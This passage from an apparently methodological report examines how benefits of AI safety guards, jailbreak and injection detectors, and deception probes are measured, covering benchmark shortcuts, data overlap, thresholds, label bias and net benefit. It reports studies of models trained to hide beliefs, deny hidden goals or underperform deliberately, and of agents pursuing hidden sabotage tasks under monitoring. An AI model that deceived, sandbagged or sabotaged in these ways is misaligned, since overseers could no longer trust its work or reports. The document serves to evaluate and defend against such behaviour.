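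If the evaluator knows how common each type is, reweighting can combine the separate results into an estimate for real traffic. In the invented service, 80% of harmful requests are open and 20% are disguised:

gain in recall = 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 27.5 = 6.0 percentage points

This has the same limits as reweighting to the base rate, and no weighting can correct a test with no disguised requests at all.

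The shares are also hard to measure, because an operator mostly sees the harmful requests that its controls catch. The existing stack catches 795 open requests and 105 disguised ones, so disguised requests appear to make up about 12% of harmful requests instead of 20%. With those shares, the estimated gain would be only 3.8 points. A random sample that includes unflagged requests would correct the estimate, but attackers may disguise more of their requests once the new guard starts blocking the open ones.

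## How benchmarks overstate the benefit

A benchmark with a realistic mix of cases can still overstate what a new control adds, because developers often train and tune the control on data much like the test cases. This raises the control's score but not the score of an untrained baseline, such as a general model with a short prompt, so the benchmark exaggerates the difference between them.

### Shortcuts that identify the dataset

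Developers of attack detectors often combine several public datasets and split each one between training and testing. A detector can then score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merging two very similar ones to leave 17 sources. Six sources contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. For example, every prompt from the Enron email collection was harmless, so a detector could classify them correctly by passing anything formatted like an Enron email.

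The detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where each training set includes prompts from every source. Fomin then left out each of the 17 sources in turn, trained the probe on the other 16 and scored the prompts from the missing source. The AUROC for the pooled scores was 0.912, so the probe put 8.8% of harmful and harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may not be on the same scale. But an operator has a similar problem, because it must choose a threshold before a new kind of traffic arrives.

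Holding out a source from the training data reduces the probe's measured gain most clearly for attempts to extract a password. A Llama model with a simple prompt and no further training caught 32% of these attempts. The probe caught 99.5% when its training data included that source and 79% when it did not, so its apparent gain over the prompted model falls from about 68 points to 47. On openly harmful requests, the probe showed no gain once the sources were held out. It caught 70% with a false positive rate of 6.8%, while the prompted model caught 86% with a rate of 4.4%.

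To find the shortcuts, Fomin examined the 50 most heavily weighted features in a probe that used a sparse autoencoder, and calculated how much of its weight each feature kept when a dataset was missing from training:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature that detects attacks in general should have a retention near 1. Fourteen of the 50 features fell below 0.5, though the count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. Some of the 14 shortcuts identified a dataset, for example by its email formatting or code patterns. Others were harder to spot because they were much more active on attacks than on harmless prompts. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

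Deleting the 14 features barely changed the AUROC, because other features carried the same information. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, and none came close to eliminating the gap. For now, developers can measure the effect of shortcuts more easily than they can remove it.

### Overlap between training and test data

A guard's training data sometimes includes the test prompts. *Baszta* (2026) reports that the training data for a Polish safety classifier contained 899 of the 900 prompts in one benchmark's test set. The developers discovered this only when they audited their sources, and they then dropped the benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports overlaps of 27.1%, 10.0% and 3.2% on three of the benchmarks used to score a guard, and its text-matching method could not detect translated copies. A general model's original training data may also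 include public test prompts, but developers may have trained a guard on those prompts with the correct answers attached.

Removing duplicates from a benchmark and testing again shows how much they raised the score. An unchanged score is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound, because a detector that relies on the dataset's formatting would do just as well on the remaining prompts. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan classifiers, warns that people routinely misread this result. It therefore adds a third test on images from an outside source.

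Overlap between training and test data does not explain every good score. *StepGuard* (2026) compared each test task with the most similar training example and found little sign of copied instructions. Descriptions of software tools were more alike, but a guard trained on filtered data did not do consistently worse.

### Public prompts and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its score fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The new set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is far too small to explain the drop.

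The two sets also contain different proportions of harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything will look much better on the public set. Young's totals allow a separate estimate of recall, assuming that each guard passed all 10 harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
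|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard's accuracy falls by 26 points from the public set to the new one, but its recall hardly changes. Its recall is poor on both sets, and the harmless prompts in the public set raise its accuracy there. The other three guards catch a much smaller share of the new attacks than of the public ones.

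Memorised test prompts are only one possible cause of the fall. The public prompts were mostly explicit, while Young wrote many of the new ones in the language of business or research, so much of the fall could be because the new prompts were harder. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination and that the choice of prompts may favour attack styles expected to succeed.

A more extreme drop in a detector's score has a similar problem, and probably has more to do with the choice of task than with memorisation. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts it had not seen, and presents this as evidence of memorisation. But the 200 prompts came from a benchmark of plain harmful and harmless requests, and the detector is designed to find injected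 instructions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says that it does not detect jailbreaks either. Fomin found that the same detector flagged all of the password-extraction attempts and none of the openly harmful requests.

### Thresholds tuned on each dataset

Neves and colleagues' results for their own detector, GuardNet, show how much the threshold can change a score. On the set of 50 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased GuardNet's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. On the 200 unseen prompts, its best F1 at any threshold was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt. At that threshold, GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

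Tuning the decision threshold tends to help trained guards more than prompted models. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in South-East Asian languages, F1 for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, while a prompted Gemma model's results barely changed. An evaluator who picks the best threshold for each system on each dataset therefore inflates the trained guards' advantage. Using the usual 0.5 for every system can instead make a good guard look poor.

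A deployed control needs a threshold that works on unlabelled traffic, but thresholds often transfer badly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a probe on every ordered pair of 20 subject areas, setting the threshold for 5% false positives in one area and applying it in the other. The median false positive rate was 7%, but for one pair in twenty it was at least 26%. The probe still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair. Results vary even more for models that read images and text. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) found that thresholds set for 5% false positives produced rates between 0.4% and 52.1% on another benchmark, depending on the model. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), one threshold produced a false positive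 rate of 79%.

*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) applies one threshold to all 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks in the main evaluation of its detector, Gate, rather than tuning the threshold for each dataset. The threshold was chosen to keep the overall false positive rate at or below 1%. Gate's recall was 95.4% and its F1 was 97.4%. The F1 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly three-quarters of the prompts were attacks and flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 84.4%. These results also come from ordinary cross-validation, so Gate could still benefit from shortcuts that reveal which benchmark a prompt came from.

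Goehausen and Sousa's comparisons with competitors show how much retuning can change a result. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, Gate had an F1 of 80.2% at the common threshold, and the best competitor had 88.0%. When Goehausen and Sousa chose a new threshold on the BIPIA prompts to match the competitor's false positive rate, Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%. Matching false positive rates is fair in principle, but they used the same 125 prompts to choose the threshold and to measure the result, which they acknowledge overstates performance slightly.

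### Selective reporting

The same table of competitors can leave out results unfavourable to Gate. Lakera Guard has its own column, which includes retuned scores lower than Gate's headline scores. For all other competitors, Goehausen and Sousa print a retuned comparison only if retuning improves Gate's score. They disclose this rule in a note, but a reader of the table alone cannot tell whether a missing comparison would have been unfavourable. They also found that competitors publish false positive rates less often than any other measure, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

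A developer with many results will have something good to report by chance alone. Suppose a guard is no better than its baseline, and the measured difference on each benchmark has a standard error of 2 points. Across 16 independent benchmarks, the largest difference in the guard's favour will average about 3.5 points.

Choosing the baseline's prompt gives a developer even more room to overstate the benefit. Fomin tried four prompts for a Llama model asked to detect hidden instructions. Its recall ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The probe's recall was 68%, so a developer who reported only the prompt with the lowest recall could claim a gain of 57 points. The gain was 22 points over the prompt whose false positive rate was almost the same as the probe's.

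A small set of models can also produce a strong correlation by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rank on different tests of agent safety. Among seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

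### Gains from general capability

A guard built on a newer language model may beat an older guard simply because the newer model understands text better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a broader version of this problem in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks as they become more capable in general. If so, a developer could present gains in general capability as progress in safety.

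They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, converted them to a common scale, and used the weighted combination that varied most between models (the first principal component) as each model's capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety score, which is 1 if the two rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

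The correlation with capability was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. For three kinds of jailbreak it was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason, but a developer who credits a safety technique with the improvement has to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to this rule, and recommended designing benchmarks that do not track capability.

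Later work has found that the relationship depends heavily on what a benchmark measures. Wang and colleagues used R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with specificity. Among these models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher MMLU scores caught more unsafe behaviour but were hardly better at recognising safe behaviour. F1 was also a poor choice because answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

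*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training for safe behaviour has reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds technical and conceptual weaknesses in how they represent risk. An evaluator still needs a direct comparison to find out what a guard's special training added, and can make one by giving the guard's original base model a good prompt and testing both on the same cases.

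### Recalculating the increment

An evaluator can correct for these effects one at a time. The next table uses invented figures to compare the guard with a prompted general model when both raise the same number of false alarms. It shows how many harmful requests each one catches out of every 100 that get past the existing stack.

| Evaluation | Guard | Baseline | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
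| Vendor's benchmark, threshold tuned on each dataset | 92 | 40 | 52 |
| Whole sources held out | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| One threshold throughout | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Fresh cases from the service | 60 | 38 | 22 |
| Baseline developed on the guard's training data | 60 | 48 | 12 |

A developer can hold out sources by retraining the control once for each source, as Fomin did. This takes minutes for a linear probe but may cost too much for a large guard. A customer usually can't retrain a vendor's product, but can test it on datasets published after the vendor finished training. The margin of error should reflect the number of sources as well as the number of prompts. Fomin's 95% interval for the AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats 105,000 prompts as independent, but accuracy on individual held-out sources ranged from 43% to nearly 100%. Resampling whole sources at random would give a wider and more realistic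 interval.

A detector's threshold should stay the same on every dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, compares the false positive rate on each new harmless dataset with the intended rate. A low rate on one dataset and a high rate on another can cancel out in an average, so the evaluator should report each rate separately.

Fresh cases need to be newer than the guard's training data, and the evaluator should keep them private so that later versions cannot train on them. The cases should include plenty of harmless requests in the same style as the attacks. Young's new set had only ten harmless prompts, so it could show that guards missed business-like attacks, but not whether a guard that caught more of them would also block ordinary business questions.

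Finally, the baseline should have the same training data as the guard. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained word-count classifiers on the same data and splits as a set of probes. The classifiers were nearly as accurate as the probes, with accuracy ranging from 0.84 to 1.00 and usually above 0.95. An accuracy of 0.98 on such a test therefore shows little benefit from using a probe instead of counting words. Both methods can exploit the same shortcuts, though, so the evaluator should compare them on held-out sources. For a prompted model, the evaluator can use the training data to choose the prompt's wording and a few examples.

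The gain of 12 in the last row applies if the operator chooses between the guard and the baseline. If both catch 40 of the same requests, adding the guard to a stack that already includes the baseline catches 20 more.

### Rankings and regression tests

Developers can reply that they often need to know only which control is better. A benchmark that inflates every control's score by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

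A benchmark can rank candidates wrongly when it overstates some more than others. In Fomin's cross-validation, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B came last of four, but all four had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the differences were too small to be useful. On held-out sources, the same probe came second at 0.912, well ahead of two probes on Qwen models at 0.845 and 0.829.

A ranking can also change because the new test rewards different behaviour. Qwen3Guard dropped from first on Young's public prompts to fifth on the new ones, where Llama Guard 3 1B came top with 51.0%. Flagging every prompt would have scored 93% on the new set, and Llama Guard 3 1B misjudged 36% of harmless prompts in the full test, so its lead may come partly from flagging more prompts overall. Wang and colleagues found similar reversals between benchmarks. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not completing harmful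 tasks and the worst for recognising harmless behaviour, at 4%.

A public benchmark is more dependable as a regression test, where a developer runs the same cases before and after each update to a control. If recall falls from 91% to 80% at the same threshold, something has probably gone wrong, even if 91% was never a realistic estimate for live traffic. A rise is harder to interpret, because the developer may have added the benchmark's prompts to the training data.

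## Deciding which cases were really harmful

Even with fresh cases and a well-prepared baseline, the measured increment will be wrong if the cases are mislabeled. Every count so far has depended on a reference standard, the procedure that decides which cases are harmful. The operator of the invented service knew that 1,000 requests a day were harmful. A real operator has to rely on human reviewers, a model that grades requests, or the verdicts of its existing controls, all of which make mistakes.

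### Labels that favour one control

Label errors can make the guard seem to add more or less to the existing controls than it really does, depending on which control makes the same errors. The table shows how much the guard adds under four sets of labels.

| Source of labels | Requests labelled harmful | Extra catches | Extra false alarms | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 1,000 | 60 | 9,000 | 6 points |
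| Model that resembles the guard | 1,280 | 360 | 8,700 | 28 points |
| Existing stack's verdicts | 2,898 | 0 | 9,060 | None |
| Labeller with random errors | 1,999 | 69 | 8,991 | 3.5 points |

In the second row, the labelling model repeats some of the guard's mistakes. Of the 9,000 harmless requests that only the guard flags, it marks 300 as harmful, and of the 40 harmful requests that both controls miss, it marks 20 as harmless. The 300 requests wrongly marked harmful count as extra catches, so the guard appears to raise 24 false alarms per extra catch instead of 150. The labelling model is wrong on only 320 of a million requests, an accuracy of 99.97%, but harm is so rare that a few hundred errors among the requests only the guard flags can outnumber the real catches.

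In the third row, the operator treats everything the stack flagged as harmful and everything else as harmless. The stack then has perfect recall by definition, and the 60 harmful cases that only the guard caught all count as false alarms. Ling and colleagues similarly point out that, in medicine, treating the older test as the truth amounts to assuming that the new one adds nothing.

The labeller in the last row wrongly marks a random 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful. Neither control flags most of these requests, so they count as misses and make the gain look smaller.

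An evaluator can correct bad labels more fairly by having people relabel a random sample from all four groups of requests: those that both controls flag, those that only the guard flags, those that only the other control flags, and those that neither flags. If people checked only the cases where the guard disagrees with the label, every correction would favour the guard.

### Harm that nobody reviews

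Many operators review only what their controls flag. If reviewers checked every request flagged by the stack or the guard, they would find 960 harmful ones and miss the other 40. The stack's recall would appear to be 94% instead of 90%, the guard's 99% instead of 95%, and the combination's 100% instead of 96%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

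The counts of the guard's 60 extra catches and 9,000 extra false alarms are still correct, because reviewers saw every request that only the guard flagged. The operator can decide whether the extra catches justify the false alarms, but cannot tell how much harm remains. If reviewers checked only requests that the stack flagged, they would miss the guard's extra catches too.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method of correcting for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates their method with 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer. Only some go on to have a biopsy, which is the reference standard.

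| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Among biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction finds the share of biopsied patients with cancer for each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result, as in the last column. This lowers sensitivity to 66.7 / (66.7 + 50), or 57%. It also gives 350 cancer-free patients with normal scans and 33.3 with abnormal ones, which raises specificity to 91%.

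The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who did not. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans for biopsy because of other symptoms, the 12.5% cancer rate would be too high for the remaining 360. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* similarly warns about referrals that depend on more than the test result. For an AI service, the assumption fails if reviewers see unflagged requests only when a user complains.

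Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on very few cases. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the reference test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86, which made them about as imprecise as estimates from a fully verified study of 100 patients.

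### Reviewing a sample of unflagged traffic

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues extended the correction to three prostate cancer tests in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022). They repeat the standard advice to give the reference test to a random sample of people who test negative. This matters in their own data, where 221 of the 403 men tested negative on all three tests and only one of those 221 had a biopsy. He had it because software had spotted a suspicious area on his scan, so the correction uses one unusual man to represent the other 220.

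A cervical screening study in India, *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, randomly selected some women who had screened negative for further examination. The researchers weighted the 670 women with biopsy results to represent the full cohort of 2,331, calculating the weights separately for each combination of results on the three tests.

An AI operator can do the same with the four groups of requests. The operator weights each reviewed request by the size of its group divided by the number of requests reviewed in that group.

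| Flagged by | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,880 | 940 | 445 | 2 | 890 |
| Stack only | 1,018 | 509 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Guard only | 9,060 | 4,530 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Neither | 988,042 | 49,402 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The estimates match the true counts because the example assumes an average sample. In practice, the estimate in the last row is very uncertain. Two harmful requests in a sample that size are consistent with about 5 to 144 in the whole group, so the guard's conditional recall could be between 29% and 92%.

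To save money, an operator might have people review the flagged requests and a model label the rest. Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. If the labelling model misses the same disguised requests as the controls, those requests will be counted as harmless.

### Estimating the increment without a perfect reference

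Some conditions have no test that settles the matter. Latent tuberculosis is one, so Ling and colleagues treated each person's true status as unknown and estimated it from the pattern of results on the skin test and the blood test. This is a latent class model. If the tests' errors are independent, the share of people who test positive on both is

P(both positive) = πr₁r₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂

where π is again the base rate, and r and f are each test's sensitivity and false positive rate. The other three combinations of results have similar equations. The four shares must add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent facts, but there are five unknowns. At least two of them need outside information. In Bayesian statistics this takes the form of a prior, a range of plausible values that the data then update.

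The skin test and the blood test both measure immune responses to the same bacterium, so their errors are probably not independent. Ling and colleagues therefore added two covariances, one for infected people and one for uninfected people:

P(both positive) = π(r₁r₂ + c₁) + (1 − π)(f₁f₂ + c₂)

There are now seven unknowns, and at least four need outside information. The researchers took priors for both tests' sensitivity and specificity from an earlier meta-analysis. They also assumed that neither covariance was negative, meaning that an error by one test does not make an error by the other less likely.

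The blood test raised the AUROC by an estimated 0.08 among the Indian health workers and 0.21 among the Portuguese ones. The best way to combine it with the skin test also differed. In India, diagnosing infection when either test was positive raised the number of people classified correctly from 611 to 673 out of 719. In Portugal, where the skin test is less specific, requiring both tests to be positive raised the number from 749 to 995 out of 1,218.

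These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In one simulation, ignoring the dependence between the tests raised the estimated AUROC gain from 0.11 to 0.15. In another, the researchers fixed the old test's sensitivity at 0.8 when it was really 0.7, and its specificity at 0.925 when it was really 0.9. As a result, the 95% intervals for the increment never contained the true value. Using wide priors instead of fixed values made the intervals much more reliable. The Portuguese estimates also conflict somewhat with the researchers' assumptions, since the model put the skin test's specificity at 46%, below the assumed range of 55% to 65%.

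Dependence could mislead an AI operator even more, because the stack and the guard share far more false alarms than they would if they erred independently. Both flag the same 1,880 requests each day, of which only 890 are harmful, but a model that assumed independence would tend to classify nearly all of them as harmful.

### Agreement between human raters and LLM judges

Most evaluations of AI safeguards now use an LLM judge to label cases and check a sample against human labels. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between people and the majority vote of several judges, on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. That may be good enough for a balanced benchmark, but harmful requests are rare in the invented service. If the judges were wrong on 6% of its harmful requests and 6% of its harmless ones, they would label 59,940 harmless requests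 as harmful, along with 940 that really were.

Percentage agreement can also be high by chance. If two raters each call a random 5% of cases harmful, they will agree on 90.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For those two raters, 94% agreement would give a κ of only 0.37. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, the judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but κ was between 0.33 and 0.39. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, found a κ of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human raters on 3,000 answers.

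People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges gave exactly the same severity score as human raters for about 85% of reasoning texts and 87% of final answers. The judges matched the human raters at least as often as the raters matched each other, though the sample had only 80 items.

LLM judges are least consistent where harm is a matter of opinion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges rated the same requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated 13% of the requests safe and another rated 81% safe, partly because the first labelled most of them "dual use". The choice of judge would therefore change the base rate severalfold. The judges were mostly small or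 older models, and stronger ones may agree more.

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its count of harmful cases with the formula that converts a flag rate into a base rate. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. The correction does not work when the judge misses nearly every harmful case. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored AI agents in production caught only about a fifth of known types of defect. In one batch, it reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was still zero or below.

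The correction can also distort a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of error rates to two systems can bias the estimated difference between them or reverse its sign. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 70. A new guard stops 50 of those 70, so 50 harmful answers remain, of which the judge flags 20. If the evaluator still assumes 70% recall, the corrected estimate is about 29 harmful answers instead of 50. The evaluator needs to measure the judge's error rates again with the guard in place.

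Human reviewers also need to label requests without knowing the controls' results, because a reviewer who knows that the guard flagged a request may look harder for something wrong with it. The experts in *MHSafeEval* worked separately and did not know the judge's verdicts. In the prostate study, the staff who ran each test did not know the other tests' results. An AI operator can do much the same by mixing flagged and unflagged requests in one review queue and hiding the controls' scores.

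### Labels for deception

Reviewers can usually decide whether a bomb recipe is harmful by reading it. Deception by a model is harder to label, because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

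There are three reasons why a false statement by a model may not be a lie. The statement may be a reflex, as when researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model may be playing a role. In one benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to answer the president's question about a security breach, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture, as if it were writing fiction. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this so firmly that it may have believed it.

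Agreement between raters does not solve this problem, because two experts can agree that an answer is misleading without knowing whether the model meant it to be. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled 600 scenarios and agreed almost perfectly in most subject areas. In education, κ was only 0.55, because it was hard to tell strategic vagueness from simplification for students.

Most examples of deception are staged, through instructions, role-play or special training. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on staged deception might also work on the real thing, but they argue that nobody can check this without real examples. They say that studying models in ordinary use is promising but leaves even more rival explanations for each case. Research on human lies has a related problem. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026)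 estimates that accuracy is 5.7 percentage points higher in studies where researchers could not verify who was lying.

### Replies from 2026

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to meet the objection by training 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and keeping only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed that belief. On models prompted to lie, three detectors that read activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the specially trained models, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, so results from prompted lies did not predict performance well even on another kind of staged lie.

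An LLM judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favoured this judge, because they had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Labelling requests with a model that resembles the guard creates the same problem. The researchers also point out that the problem is hard to avoid, since showing what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection.

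*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that some probes depend on how researchers staged the lies. The researchers had three models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther, so the instructions alone revealed which answers were false. When the researchers put true and false answers under the same flat-earther-style instructions, the AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Two of the eight existing probes hardly changed. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies because users receive the same false content either way, whereas Smith and colleagues doubt that role-play is deception. A flag on a role-played falsehood could therefore count as a correct detection or a false alarm, depending on the definition used.

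In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by labelling "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training required it to learn the fact. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset of 163,016 conversations are wrong. But they measured this against the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate leaves out any errors the labels share with that model.

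Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of them but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths. They argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That is plausible, but questioning labels only where a detector fails can raise its score and never lower it. The probes did about as well as a simple baseline, which asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913 for the baseline and 0.908 for the probe.

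The probes had a clearer advantage in detecting sabotage by AI agents. The best probe on the largest Qwen model was compared with a language model that read the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the first harmful action onward. The researchers had instructed the agents to pursue a hidden task, and they set the thresholds on the test data, so the gain may differ in real use. An LLM judge labelled each action by whether it served the assigned task or the hidden one, which did not require deciding what the agent believed. Cooney and colleagues note that labels for behaviour may be enough when a detector is meant to help catch harmful acts. An operator considering a deception probe can label the agent's actions, such as deleting a log or sending data to an outsider, and count how many harmful ones the probe flags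 that the existing controls let through.

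## Weighing extra catches against extra costs

Once the labels are reliable, an operator can see that adding the guard to the existing stack stops 60 more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones per day. Accuracy measures can't settle whether this is a good trade, because they leave out how bad each kind of error is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a new medical test that raises specificity by 10% and lowers sensitivity by 5%. Whether doctors should switch to it depends on how harmful it is to miss a case compared with treating someone unnecessarily.

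### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built this comparison of harms into a single measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from a threshold probability, p, which here is the probability of harm at which the operator would just be willing to block a request. Suppose that blocking a harmful request is worth B to the operator and blocking a harmless one costs C. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. At the threshold, the two balance:

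pB = (1 − p)C, so C / B = p / (1 − p)

An operator who would block at a 1% probability of harm therefore considers a false alarm 1/99 as bad as a miss. Over n requests, a control is worth TP × B − FP × C more than blocking nothing. Dividing by B and by n gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per request. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation to working out the profit of a wine importer who earns dollars and spends euros. The odds p / (1 − p), where p is the threshold probability, serve as the exchange rate for converting false alarms into catches.

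To choose p, the operator can ask how many customers it would turn away to stop one harmful request. In the 2019 guide's example, a doctor would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which implies a p of 10%. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* reaches the same figure by assigning a value to each outcome. Finding a cancer raises the value from 0.35 to 0.8, and an unnecessary biopsy lowers it from 1 to 0.95, so the gain is nine times the loss. At a cut-point of 25%, which does not fit those values, net benefit favoured a prediction model, even though a biopsy for every man was better under those values.

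For every million requests, adding the guard to the existing stack changes the number of catches, net of false alarms, by

60 − 9,000 × p / (1 − p)

The guard's net benefit is about +15 at a threshold probability p of 0.5% and −31 at 1%. It breaks even at odds of 1 to 150, or a p of about 0.66%. This equals the share of its added flags that are on harmful requests, because net benefit is positive exactly when positive predictive value exceeds p, as Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*. An operator should therefore add this guard if it would accept more than 150 wrongly blocked requests to stop one harmful request.

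### Decision curves

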